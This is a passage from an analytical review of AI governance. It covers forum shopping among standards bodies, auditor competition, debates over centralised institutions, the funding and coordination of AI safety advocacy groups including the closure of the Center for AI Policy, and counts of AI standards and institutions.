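Lerner and Tirole are more sceptical of regulation. In their model, regulation cannot improve on private choices when a standard is mildly attractive, and partial regulation reduces social welfare when a standard is attractive. But in their model, the people who adopt a standard also bear its consequences, and with AI these are often different people. When an employer buys a system for screening job applicants, for example, the applicants suffer from its mistakes. An approval could satisfy the employer and still be far too lenient to protect the applicants. Lerner and Tirole's case against regulation is much weaker in such cases, unless the employer expects lawsuits or bad publicity.

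Who pays for the approval also matters. A group of insurance companies supported Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation, in its early decades. Insurers lose money when unsafe products cause fires, so they had good reason to want accurate tests. Credit rating agencies, by contrast, typically earn their fees from the companies whose debt they rate. Mark Froeba, a former senior vice-president of the agency Moody's, described a deliberate effort to replace its culture of getting ratings right with a "business-friendly" one. That is one former insider's account, but it fits the theory, because the agency needed investors to believe its ratings while avoiding being tougher than its competitors.

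### A test on technology standards

Chiao and colleagues tested the model on 59 standards bodies, mostly in information technology, telecommunications and electronics, using each body's rules as of October 2002. The sample includes ISO, IEEE, CEN, ETSI and the ITU's standards arm, all of which now work on AI.

They could not observe a body's friendliness to sponsors directly, so they scored it from 0 to 4. A body got a point for each of these features:

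- It was a special interest group, often a small club of patent holders.
- All its members were companies.
- It approved standards by simple majority.
- It was younger than the median body, which dated from 1995.

A second score measured how much the body demanded of sponsors, based on whether they had to license their patents free of charge, or at least on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, and whether they had to accept the body's procedure for settling disputes.

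The two scores had a correlation of −0.53, so friendlier bodies tended to demand less. Bodies that required free licences averaged 0.6 on the friendliness score, against 1.6 for the rest. The relationship held when Chiao and colleagues controlled for the type of technology.

This agrees with the model, but so would a simpler explanation. Patent holders who run a body will probably write rules that suit patent holders, whether or not anyone is forum shopping. Chiao and colleagues partly address this. Their theory predicts a weaker relationship where sponsors have few bodies to choose from, so they split the sample by the number of rivals in each body's field. In crowded fields, three of the four features of friendliness had a statistically significant link with weaker demands. In less crowded fields none did, although the combined score was linked to weaker demands in both. With 29 bodies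 in one group and 26 in the other, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The evidence is weaker for the model's other prediction, that strong proposals go to friendly bodies. Chiao and colleagues had no measure of a proposal's quality, so they used the maturity of the technical field instead. Bodies in mature fields averaged 1.7 for friendliness and the others 1.1, a difference just short of significance at the usual 5% level. Also, in the 2006 version, the coefficient listed for a regression meant to confirm the pattern has the opposite sign to the one given in the text.

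In the study, the number of other bodies in a field, about 14 on average, had no significant relationship with how much a body demanded of sponsors. If competition always drove requirements down, bodies in crowded fields should have demanded less. But the study compares bodies at one moment, so it can't show whether bodies relaxed their rules when a rival appeared. It also leaves out bodies that had already closed, which may have been the ones competition hurt most.

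The study applies only partly to AI. Its measure of strictness is mostly about patents, which matter a great deal when two phones have to exchange data but much less for a management standard like ISO/IEC 42001, where the sponsor's concession would be something like publishing test results or letting outsiders inspect a system. A comparable study of AI standards would need to score those requirements and record which bodies companies considered and turned down.

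### Coffee and timber

Rival sustainability labels resemble AI management standards more closely, because both set rules for how an organisation behaves. Coffee growers, for example, can seek approval from several schemes. Reinecke, Manning and von Hagen found in *The Emergence of a Standards Market* (2012) that these rival standards had become increasingly similar without any one replacing the rest. The standards bodies converged on core requirements and on rules for how a credible scheme should operate, but distinguished themselves in other ways. Fairtrade guarantees growers a minimum price, while the 4C code was designed as an easier first step for mainstream producers.

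Both tendencies fit the forum-shopping model. If the users are coffee roasters who fear criticism from campaigners, a scheme much less strict than the others is worth little to them. But a scheme identical to its rivals gives growers and roasters no reason to choose it. Two of the closest rivals, UTZ and the Rainforest Alliance, merged in 2018.

Schemes can converge on a weak rule as easily as on a strict one, so convergence does not mean that requirements rose. An entry-level code may bring in growers whom the stricter schemes would never have reached. It may also give roasters a cheaper way to call their coffee sustainable. To tell which effect was larger, researchers would need to know what growers and roasters would have done without the code.

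In forestry, a stricter certification standard clearly reduced participation, and its benefit was uncertain. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which environmental groups helped to found in 1993, competes with PEFC, which forest owners set up a few years later. When the FSC changed its standard to give more protection to large undisturbed forests, Russian logging concessions that contained such forest became less likely to obtain or keep its certificate than concessions without any. Researchers who matched certification records with satellite data found signs that the change helped to conserve these forests where the certificate remained, but they found no reduction in the loss of tree cover inside them. Owners who gave up the certificate could turn to PEFC or do without one, so a strict body can lose members even if it has no rival.

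### Competition among auditors

An auditor usually checks a company against the standard, and the company can often choose the auditor too. A strict standard may achieve little if auditors compete for clients by being lenient.

Faveri and Auld (2024), in *Design-by-Analogy*, ask how far experience in environmental protection, farming and international banking can inform newer AI certification programmes, such as Denmark's D-seal. The certification procedure is broadly the same across programmes. An organisation applies, an auditor (usually an accredited outsider) assesses it, and the programme can suspend the certificate if the organisation keeps breaking the rules. Their earlier paper, Faveri and Auld (2023), *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations*, draws more specific lessons from audits of biofuels, food safety and data privacy. They caution governments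 against assuming that enough competent auditors exist, and note that audit fees burden small firms most. Letting companies choose among auditors can make audits more efficient, but it can also reduce their quality. They think regulators can counter this by overseeing both the auditors and the market for audits.

An audit can also fail even when the auditor follows the standard. Faveri and Auld cite Rana Plaza, a factory building in Bangladesh that collapsed in 2013 and killed 1,134 workers. An auditor had checked the facility against an industry code of conduct that did not cover structural safety. A company choosing between two AI standards may similarly prefer the one that leaves out the company's worst problem, even if that standard is stricter on everything else. A single score for strictness, like b in the example, would not show this omission.

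Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, see the same danger among the organisations that train and certify AI auditors. Two had already launched certificates, and more would probably follow. These organisations may compete by making certificates cheaper and quicker to get, since they earn money from them. Faveri and colleagues base this prediction on incentives and on other fields, because the AI programmes were too new to show whether quality had fallen. They want governments to set minimum requirements for training. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* goes further by arguing for a dedicated body to keep developing audit standards, because scattered efforts make it hard for any method to become standard.

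Private certification can also affect whether a government regulates. An article by Auld, Casovan, Clarke and Faveri, summarised by the Responsible AI Institute, describes companies and civil society groups using certification to fend off state intervention, to push states towards particular rules, and to lead by example. The same certificate could therefore help an advocacy group that wants a law or give its opponents an argument that no law is needed. It would help the opponents more if legislators couldn't tell a strict certificate from a lenient one.

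### One forum or many

Governments also forum-shop. Raustiala and Victor developed the idea of a regime complex in a 2004 article on plant genetic resources, the seeds and genes used to breed crops. Agreements on trade, farming and biodiversity all covered the subject, and none had authority over the others. A state that disliked a rule in one forum could promote a conflicting rule in another and so create pressure to change the first. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) describes AI governance as another regime complex, with partly overlapping arrangements and no clear centre.

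A dissatisfied coalition can also set up its own forum. In *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), Morse and Keohane call this competitive regime creation, and distinguish it from moving an issue to another existing institution. For example, campaigners and sympathetic states grew tired of slow talks on landmines under the UN's convention on conventional weapons, so they negotiated the Ottawa Treaty, which bans landmines, outside it. Activists frustrated by the same convention's progress on autonomous weapons have threatened to do the same. The new forum let willing states act without waiting for the others, but the treaty does not bind states that did not join.

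Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, use this and other historical cases to ask whether AI needs a single international institution. Their best argument in favour is that a central body has the power to settle contradictions. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons as a substitute for ozone-depleting chemicals. Hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases, which created a problem for climate policy, and it took decades to amend the protocol. The World Trade Organization, by contrast, is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Cihon and colleagues count this as evidence of the benefits of central authority, but an environmental advocate might reasonably see a danger in it, since one strong institution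 weakened the work of others without acting.

Each additional forum also adds costs for travel, monitoring and experts, and small civil society organisations are the first to drop out. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google's philanthropic arm, describes a related problem for companies, some of which are unsure which AI standards to follow and whom to hire to check their compliance.

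The main argument against a central body is that it may be slow to create and hard to correct. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. The later talks also covered far more than tariffs, so the number of parties explains only part of the delay. A central institution also has to choose between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement kept its legal obligations weak so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the country later left.

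The effect on lobbying is harder to predict. A single institution is easier for companies to capture because they have only one target. But when there are many, only the richest participants can send people to all of them. The history of intellectual property rules suggests that the second problem is serious. Developing countries raised these rules in a UN trade body, but developed countries resisted discussing them there and moved them first to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the developing countries' protests. Cihon and colleagues note that the United States has led most successful moves of this kind. The main exception among their cases is landmines, where campaigners had the support of states willing to host and sign a treaty. An AI advocacy group without such allies could gain a new forum and still lack the staff to influence it.

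Cihon and colleagues conclude that the design of a central body matters more than whether governance is centralised, and that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation. They chose their cases as examples of each side of the argument, so the cases can't show how often each outcome occurs. The cases also can't separate the effect of an institution's structure from the effect of the power behind it. The WTO had American support, as they acknowledge, and might have achieved much less without it.

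Most of these examples are also treaties between states, whereas ISO or IEEE can publish a standard without any government ratifying it. New technical bodies are therefore easier to start and to ignore. For now, Cihon and colleagues recommend monitoring whether the institutions contradict one another, coordinate, and fill gaps, using expert surveys and automated comparison of the institutions' texts. Text comparison can find two requirements that conflict on paper, but finding out whether any company has to meet both would take a survey.

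## Funding records and first-hand accounts from AI advocates

A new advocacy group adds to a cause's resources only if it brings in money that its allies would not have received anyway. For groups that want AI safety rules, this depends on a few very large donors. Public grant lists identify most of these donors but reveal little about how much of their money pays for advocacy. Advocates' own accounts provide some of this information, though most of the people who wrote them wanted funding for advocacy to rise.

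### Who pays for AI safety work

Coefficient Giving, which changed its name from Open Philanthropy in 2025, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, put its total grants to the field at $330 million by 2023. In 2025 alone, it gave roughly that much again.

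Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking grants, estimates what each funder gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. The figures cover all AI safety work, including technical research and training, and Manifund calls many of them best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
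| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | $7 million | No estimate |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No estimate | $100 million |

Including the smaller funders in the digest, the 2025 figures add up to about $573 million. Coefficient gave 71% of that, Longview (which mainly advises wealthy donors) about 10%, the SFF 6% and FLI 1%. Coefficient's share depends on what counts as AI safety. About $85 million of its total came from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, and excluding that fund lowers its share to about two-thirds. Some money may also be counted twice, because one funder can give through another.

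The estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, and Coefficient's share falls to 54%. But these are mostly plans, and Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks of every kind. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that it has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but by November it had not published a list of them. Astralis looks like a clearer case of diversification because it pools money from more than a dozen donors and accepts none from major AI companies or their employees.

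Counting funders also overstates the number of donors. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, funds the SFF, and Moskovitz joined him for its main 2026 round. Tallinn is paying $34.1 million of that round, and Moskovitz, who also funds Coefficient, is paying $29.0 million, or 46%. Both men have also backed Lightcone Commons, a pooled fund announced in July 2026. A group with grants from Coefficient, the SFF and Lightcone Commons would have three funders, but it could lose money from all three if Moskovitz changed his mind about AI policy.

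Coefficient Giving is trying to bring in other donors. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation in 2025, more than double the previous amount. The $200 million covers all its causes, which received over $1 billion in total.

Several people can still influence how one donor's money is distributed. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how twelve evaluators, in three panels, estimated how much good each applicant would do with each extra dollar. Tallinn then decided how far to follow each evaluator. The panels often disagreed. For Encode, a group that lobbies in Congress and the states, one panel recommended $504,000, another $12,000 and the third nothing. The evaluators discussed applicants during the round, so their judgements were not fully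 independent. Even so, two groups that share this funder may have less in common than opponents could suggest.

A separate set of donors funds work on AI's social effects. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes a pooled fund whose recipients include 12 organisations working on subjects such as democracy, workers' rights and journalism. Groups funded by different sets of donors could ask for the same law without competing for the same grants, though they would still need time with the same legislators.

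### How much reaches advocacy

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says the organization committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024. Manifund reports that the equivalent figure for 2025 was $351 million. Neither total separates lobbying from research, and neither description mentions policy grants.

Any percentage for advocacy calculated from Coefficient's public database could also be badly wrong, because the database is incomplete. Manifund found that it leaves out a $160 million grant announced in July 2026, which equals two-thirds of everything the database lists for Coefficient's main AI fund that year.

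The SFF's list is more useful because it names most recipients and gives amounts. In 2025, the SFF recommended $1.64 million for the AI Policy Institute, $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, $516,000 for Encode and $383,000 for the Secure AI Project, which promotes state bills. These four advocacy groups account for about $3.3 million, or 10% of the round. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an outside count based on the recipients' websites, estimates that $29.4 million of the round went to AI, which would make the four groups' share of AI funding 11%. The share would be much higher if it included think tanks that publish policy proposals.

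The only estimate for the whole field is a rough one by a former employee of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group that closed in 2025. Publicly listed grants suggested that less than 2% of AI safety money went to lobbying and similar work. Allowing for unlisted grants, the former employee was 90% confident that the true share was between 1% and 15%, and someone familiar with the funders suggested 2.5%. A 2.5% share would be about $20 million a year if the field spent $800 million, or $14 million on Manifund's figures for 2025. The estimate is weak evidence because its range is fifteenfold and the former employee wanted more money for advocacy, but it is consistent with the SFF list, in which lobbying also receives a small part of the total.

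Grant lists also omit advocacy that a funder carries out itself. FLI's eight grants in 2025 came to $7.08 million, the largest being $2.3 million for the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. FLI also has its own 501(c)(4), whose spending would not appear in a list of grants to others. Annual tax returns would show more, since they report an organisation's total spending and not just what one donor gave it.

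The law partly explains why lobbying receives a small share. Donors cannot deduct gifts to a 501(c)(4), and many foundations and donor-advised funds cannot give to one. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made grants of up to a few hundred thousand dollars, closed in August 2026. Its outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over some grants, including those for work close to policy. Small donors face fewer obstacles, so their money may matter more to lobbying groups than its amount suggests.

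The SFF has tried to draw in such donors with matching pledges, which pay out only if other people give too. These pledges made up about $9.7 million of its 2025 round, but they may simply move gifts from one AI group to another. None of the four advocacy groups' recommendations included a pledge, but the think tank IAPS was offered $300,000 of its $572,000 as a matching pledge.

### Research, lobbying, campaigning and watchdogs

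The largest recorded sums go to research. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient and the SFF among the main supporters of one technical research group. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* reproduces the record of an $11.5 million Coefficient grant to IAPS over two years. That grant is about three and a half times what the SFF recommended in 2025 for the four advocacy groups combined.

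| Organisation | Main work | Recorded funding |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Technical research and training | Over $30 million committed in 2025, several funders |
| IAPS | Policy research | $11.5 million over two years, Coefficient |
| AI Policy Institute | Polling, research and lobbying | $1.64 million, SFF |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Federal lobbying | $0.77 million, SFF |
| Encode | Federal and state lobbying | $0.52 million, SFF |
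| Secure AI Project | State lobbying | $0.38 million, SFF |
| AI Lab Watch | Monitoring AI companies | $0.37 million, SFF |

The table lists grants and commitments rather than budgets, so it cannot be used to rank the organisations by size. Encode, for example, has also received a grant from FLI. ARI, which the former CAIP employee says has the largest team working on the issue, received a significant contribution on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.

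Jason Green-Lowe, who directed CAIP, estimates in *An Activist View of AI Governance* that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. He counted people working on American policy and left out organisations devoted to recruitment, fundraising or conferences. His former colleague thought five to one was more realistic. Their estimates may differ because a think tank researcher who briefs a Senate committee could reasonably count as either a researcher or an advocate.

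The lobbying groups specialise to some extent. The Secure AI Project works in state legislatures, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund concentrates on national security and the control of advanced chips. PauseAI US combines lobbying with public campaigning through more than 15 local groups, which hold information sessions and teach people how to contact their representatives. This resembles the division into niches that Gray and Lowery described, but the niches overlap in Congress, where CAIP, ARI, PauseAI US and the AI Policy Network all sought to influence members.

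Watchdog work appears smaller but may be growing. Besides AI Lab Watch, it includes OAISIS, for which the SFF's 2025 round included $251,000, routed through a German whistleblowers' charity. The SFF has since announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between rival AI companies. The prize is meant to fund action by the companies themselves, so little of it may reach independent watchdogs.

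The same 2025 round also gave $328,000 to AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research, so one donor was supporting both lobbying for AI laws and work on AI standards. Such a donor could pay a standards specialist to check whether a clause that a lobbying group wants could practically be turned into a standard, but the grant list records only "general support" and doesn't show whether anyone did this.

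### What the groups ask for

Even when two groups receive grants for similar work, their effect on policy depends on whether their requests are compatible. Comparing requests by hand is slow when officials receive hundreds of proposals. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could automate part of this work by scoring how strongly a text emphasises each of five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Experts helped design the scoring rules, and the researchers compared a model built around those rules with commercial language models, whose results can change with the wording of a prompt.

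The scores measure emphasis, and Carvão and colleagues do not claim to measure whether a policy would work. The method is therefore good at finding overlap in subject but poor at finding conflicting requests. For example, a proposal to license AI developers and a proposal to replace licences with legal liability might both score highly on safety, even though an official could not accept both.

A hand comparison of some of the main requests suggests that many are compatible, at least on paper. CAIP wanted a licensing system with independent auditors. PauseAI US wants a global treaty banning the development of AI systems more capable than people until someone can show how to keep them under control. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has supported ways to verify the location of advanced chips. Tallinn, a funder, favours liability laws, off-switches and data-centre certification, among other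 measures. A legislature could pass chip verification, liability and licensing together, and chip verification might help enforce a treaty.

When legislators have time for only one bill, a group whose request comes second may gain nothing, even though it disagrees with nobody. In an online discussion of policy proposals that lacked advocates, an employee of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, complained that everyone in the movement was pushing their own idea. CeSIA's candidate for a common request was international "red lines" that no AI system may cross, but the employee conceded that existing versions were too vague to implement. Vague wording may make agreement easier at first but only postpone the dispute over details.

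### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

CAIP was unusual in lobbying Congress openly about catastrophic risks from AI. Alongside its licensing proposal, it drafted narrower bills on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and safety planning by AI companies. In two years, it held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff and gave eight briefings that reached over 150 staffers.

CAIP ran out of money in 2025 and closed. Beforehand, Green-Lowe wrote in *Please Donate to CAIP (Post 1 of 7 on AI Governance)* that traditional donors would not fund its continued work and that it would have to shut down unless it raised more within 30 days. He warned that closing would damage its relationships in Congress and make it harder for later advocates to gain a hearing.

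CAIP's influence is hard to establish, and the former employee says nobody really knows how much impact it had. The former employee writes that congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to three draft bills, and that it publicly endorsed about a dozen bills. A congressman it had endorsed later wrote to AI companies in language that echoed its candidate survey. These are the organisation's own claims, and the similar wording does not show whether he took the idea from CAIP or another group.

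CAIP's closure offers a rare chance to see whether other groups were duplicating its work. If they were, they should have been able to take over quickly. The former employee knew of no advocacy organisation that was still developing concrete legislation as strong as CAIP's proposals, and CAIP had been the only listed endorser of a bill on screening orders for synthetic DNA. This suggests that part of its work was not duplicated. However, the former employee wanted a successor to CAIP and made this observation soon after the closure. Meeting records from the offices CAIP used to brief would be better evidence, since they might show whether another group took over or the offices stopped discussing the subject.

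Green-Lowe argues in a series of posts that CAIP's difficulties reflected a wider mistake. He writes that good policy ideas do not spread by themselves and that most governance research is too abstract to help a legislator. He thinks the main obstacle to AI safety is developers' bad incentives, which researchers already understand fairly well but which take political effort to change. The result is what he calls orphaned policies, worked-out proposals that nobody is promoting.

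The three-to-one ratio does not prove Green-Lowe's case. The right balance depends on what the next researcher or advocate would add, and a field with many unfinished proposals may need more researchers to finish them. His complaint about abstraction could also be an argument for different research. Coefficient Giving invites proposals to develop policies in enough detail for governments to debate and implement them. That work would address his complaint, but it would not provide anyone to lobby for the finished policies. Counting completed draft bills that lack a sponsor would test his argument better than counting researchers.

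### Why funders declined

Green-Lowe also blamed the way funders make decisions. In replies to commenters, he wrote that funders had relied far too heavily on one person's loss of interest in CAIP, which was mostly for private reasons. He said they seemed to have no formal criteria for grants and judged organisations by "vibes". Elsewhere in the series, he suggested that funders favour research because so many of their own staff come from academic research.

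His former colleague was more critical of CAIP itself, writing that it had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise, and that two members of the founding team had left early. Several people who knew the funders said these problems explained the lack of money more than any general dislike of advocacy did. After hearing this, the former colleague gave CAIP's mistakes more weight. This makes the account more credible, because it weakened the post's own case for more advocacy funding.

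According to the former employee, some funders also worried that one advocacy group could take up time that officials might have given to a better one. This worry looks serious given Green-Lowe's own estimate that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, since a single meeting with CAIP could use all of that time. The former employee answered that meetings can create interest as well as take up time. Representative Bill Foster, for instance, spoke at a CAIP event where researchers demonstrated risks from AI, and later attended events held by other AI safety groups. But Foster had agreed to speak, so he may have been interested already. It would be more informative to compare offices that CAIP briefed with similar offices that it did not, especially if the comparison counted their later meetings with other groups.

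Funders also worried that clumsy advocacy could make AI safety a partisan issue or leave a flawed law in place for decades. The former employee accepted that this risk justified a higher bar for advocacy than for research, because a poor research project usually only wastes money. CAIP had tried to reduce the risk by working with both parties. The concern also helps explain why funders might care so much about who leads an advocacy group.

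Campos and Schiff describe a more general reason for disagreement. Grant-makers in this field want evidence, but they are trying to prevent events that have never happened, so they must rely on their own theories about what will help. Grant-makers also ask what would have happened without a grant. If ten other teams are working on the same problem, they will give an eleventh very little credit. Applied to lobbying, this reasoning counts against any group whose meetings another group might have held. It would have helped CAIP only if funders believed that its approach to Congress was both distinctive and good.

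One commenter suspected a financial motive, since some of the field's leading figures stood to gain if certain AI companies did well. The former employee doubted this and thought it more likely that some funders trusted the companies to act responsibly. Coefficient has since addressed the general concern. Manifund reports that, under a policy Coefficient described in October 2026, both Coefficient and Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation by default donate any equity from their investments in AI companies to an anti-malaria charity.

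Coefficient Giving has also created a separate team for US AI policy, which takes over a portfolio that Luke Muehlhauser had run alongside international work. The team's new head has long experience of national policymaking, which answers part of Green-Lowe's criticism about funders' backgrounds. Whether the change leads to more lobbying will depend on the team's grants.

### Interviews with British groups

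Green-Lowe and his colleague had both lost jobs when the money ran out, so it helps to compare their views with those of people elsewhere. In 2025, BlueDot, which trains people to work on AI safety, interviewed about 30 people, mainly in the United Kingdom, ranging from think tank researchers to grassroots campaigners. Almost every organisation wanted more public-facing advocacy. Many British people worry about AI, but few consider it a priority, and interviewees thought politicians had little reason to act without more public pressure.

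The interviews also showed that groups coordinated poorly. They kept in touch through group chats, monthly meetings and occasional conversations, but most did not know what the others were doing. BlueDot gives the example of an organisation that pays for expensive polling while others run public campaigns without knowing the results exist. It doesn't name a case, so the cost of this kind of duplication is unclear.

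Groups also undermined one another by making incompatible requests. One interviewee said this made the government think civil society could not agree on what it wanted. BlueDot concludes that such disagreement makes it easier for the government to do nothing. The argument is plausible, but it rests on an advocate's view of what officials think. An official who already opposed regulation might cite the disagreement as an excuse. Interviews with the officials who handled AI policy, or their internal notes on what each group requested, could help show whether the disagreement affected their decisions or only gave them an excuse.

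These findings seem to conflict, since more groups could make more incompatible requests, but a new group's effect may depend on what it campaigns for. Most of the interviewees agreed on building general public concern about AI, even without a specific policy to promote, and some warned against mobilising people behind narrow proposals. A campaign that persuades voters to care about AI can help every group that wants regulation, while a new group with its own draft law may help the others much less, or even give officials another reason to wait.

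Sharing information would not have removed every conflict. At the time, the government seemed to be planning a comprehensive AI bill for 2026, and interviewees disagreed about whether they wanted one. Some saw a rare opportunity, while others feared that the bill would use up political goodwill on weak rules or lead the government's AI Security Institute to lose its privileged access to companies' models. Shared polling would not have settled this dispute, because it was about strategy rather than public opinion.

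The call for more advocacy also warrants some caution, because people who work in a field often say it needs more people, and BlueDot recruits and trains them. BlueDot received a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient in 2025. It also counts public education and writing policy recommendations as advocacy, whereas the CAIP estimates mainly concern lobbying. BlueDot's interviewees might therefore have welcomed some of the think tank work that Green-Lowe considered overfunded.

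### Attempts at coordination

BlueDot knew of no organised effort to coordinate the British groups in 2025. In the United States, someone who replied to the CeSIA employee's complaint had tried to bring AI safety advocates together and called the results "somewhat helpful". The groups had different funders, principles and interests, so telling them what others were doing did not lead them to choose a common task. For example, a group that has promised its donors progress on chip exports cannot easily assign staff to another group's whistleblower bill.

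Funders are better placed to divide the work because they can pay for it. In September 2026, Coefficient handed its grants for people changing careers to BlueDot, so applicants now deal with one organisation. Lightcone Commons imports applications that groups have already submitted to several other funds. Such arrangements could save much staff time. Another new programme, grantmaking.ai, offered $1 million in 2026 and funded 33 of the 581 applications it received. The other 548 had taken time to write and brought in no money from that round.

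The SFF has gone further by asking some organisations to assess others. It asked a new nine-member advisory panel to review 30 to 35 proposed grants. It names four of the members, and three of those, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, had received SFF recommendations in 2025. They may know better than any outside evaluator whether a proposal repeats existing work, but they also compete with some applicants for money and could mistake a rival's useful work for duplication. The SFF says the panel's advice is not binding and has corrected earlier messages that implied a veto.

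A funder's preferences can also affect how groups campaign. The organisation that runs the SFF's grant process says it does not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI, and in October 2026 the fund withdrew a recommendation to one researcher because of his public statements. Such a policy may protect moderate groups from being blamed for what others say, but it may also discourage applicants from making radical demands that, according to Haines, can make a moderate request look reasonable.

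## Inventories and text comparisons of AI standards

Grant records can show that two advocacy groups do similar work, but not whether either is redundant. Inventories of AI standards similarly show that many organisations cover the same subjects, but not whether two documents on the same subject set the same requirements. Companies and officials need to know this, and they can find out only by comparing the texts.

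### Counting institutions

The political scientists Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg made the first systematic count of international AI institutions, coding more than a hundred of them for a 2025 working paper. Geith's earlier version, *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, covers 2015 to 2024 and describes the institutions' scale, diversity, density and hierarchy. In research of this kind, scale usually means the number of institutions, diversity how much they differ in type, density how far their members or mandates overlap, and hierarchy whether some have authority over others.

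Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, report that the institutions have no hierarchy, cluster in Europe and differ only weakly in function. Institutions with similar functions do not necessarily duplicate each other's work, because they can serve different countries. For example, an African Union strategy and a European one may both set principles without repeating each other's work for any government. Finding duplication would require checking whether the same states belong to two institutions and get the same advice from each.

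A hundred institutions may also be normal for such a broad subject. *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) compares AI with other international policy issues, the kind of comparison needed to judge whether that number is high.

### China's proposed organisation

In July 2025, China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Guey and colleagues asked whether it would fill an empty position or repeat an existing body. They coded fifteen international instruments and institutions, including WAICO, by who can join and what each emphasises. For each principle, such as safety or development, they gave a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and then combined five of the scores:

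orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A declaration that fully emphasised development and openness would gain 2 points and lose 0.5 for half emphasis on safety, scoring 1.5. The EU AI Act scored −2 and WAICO +2. Only WAICO and a 2023 Chinese declaration combined membership open to every state with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. Guey and colleagues concluded that no established organisation held this position.

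That conclusion depends on very small differences in the scores. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is also open to every state and scored +1, against +1.5 for the 2023 declaration. If a coder had given UNESCO half a point less for rights, the two would have tied, and the position would no longer look empty. Guey and colleagues have not yet tested whether a second coder would give the same scores, but they published their data so others can check. The scale is also lopsided because three principles add to the score and only two subtract from it. A text that fully emphasised all five would score +1 and appear to favour sovereignty and development.

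Guey and colleagues also applied the same coding to different kinds of documents. They coded WAICO from its founding statement, but several of the other cases from negotiated legal texts, which tend to be more specific. In June 2026, WAICO still had no settled budget or voting rules. The fifteen cases are prominent examples from four political blocs, so they can't be used to estimate how common each position is.

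The development scores are more informative about overlap. None of the eight Western and like-minded bodies made closing the gap between rich and poor countries a central goal, while six of the other seven did. WAICO would therefore share its main purpose more with UNESCO and the UN's own AI bodies than with Western ones, and Guey and colleagues think it could compete with the UN for developing countries' loyalty. They also predict that few states will belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly advanced economies. Membership lists could confirm that prediction, but they would not show whether a state that stays in the UN is giving WAICO more of its diplomats' time.

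### Counting standards

The number of AI standards depends heavily on what one counts. ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database*, a shared catalogue for several standards bodies, listed more than 870 items by mid-2026. A dataset by Faveri and Marchant, which Faveri and colleagues cite, had over 1,400 in 2024 because it includes non-technical standards and standards that are related to AI but not specifically about it.

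| What the count covers | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|
| SC 42 (ISO and IEC's AI committee) | December 2020 | 6 published, 22 in development |
| SC 42 | July 2026 | 44 published, 48 in development |
| CEN-CENELEC's AI committee | July 2026 | 18 published, 35 in development |
| IEEE's entries in the Exchange Database | July 2025 | Over 100 |
| Exchange Database, all bodies | 2025 | Over 700 |
| Exchange Database, all bodies | Mid-2026 | More than 870 |
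| Faveri and Marchant's dataset | 2024 | Over 1,400 |

The figures for 2020 come from ISO's page for SC 42, and those for July 2026 from Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. SC 42's published output grew more than sevenfold between the two dates. But ISO's figures include updates, so a revision can raise the count without covering a new subject. The European committee may also adopt international standards, so one text could appear in both committees' totals.

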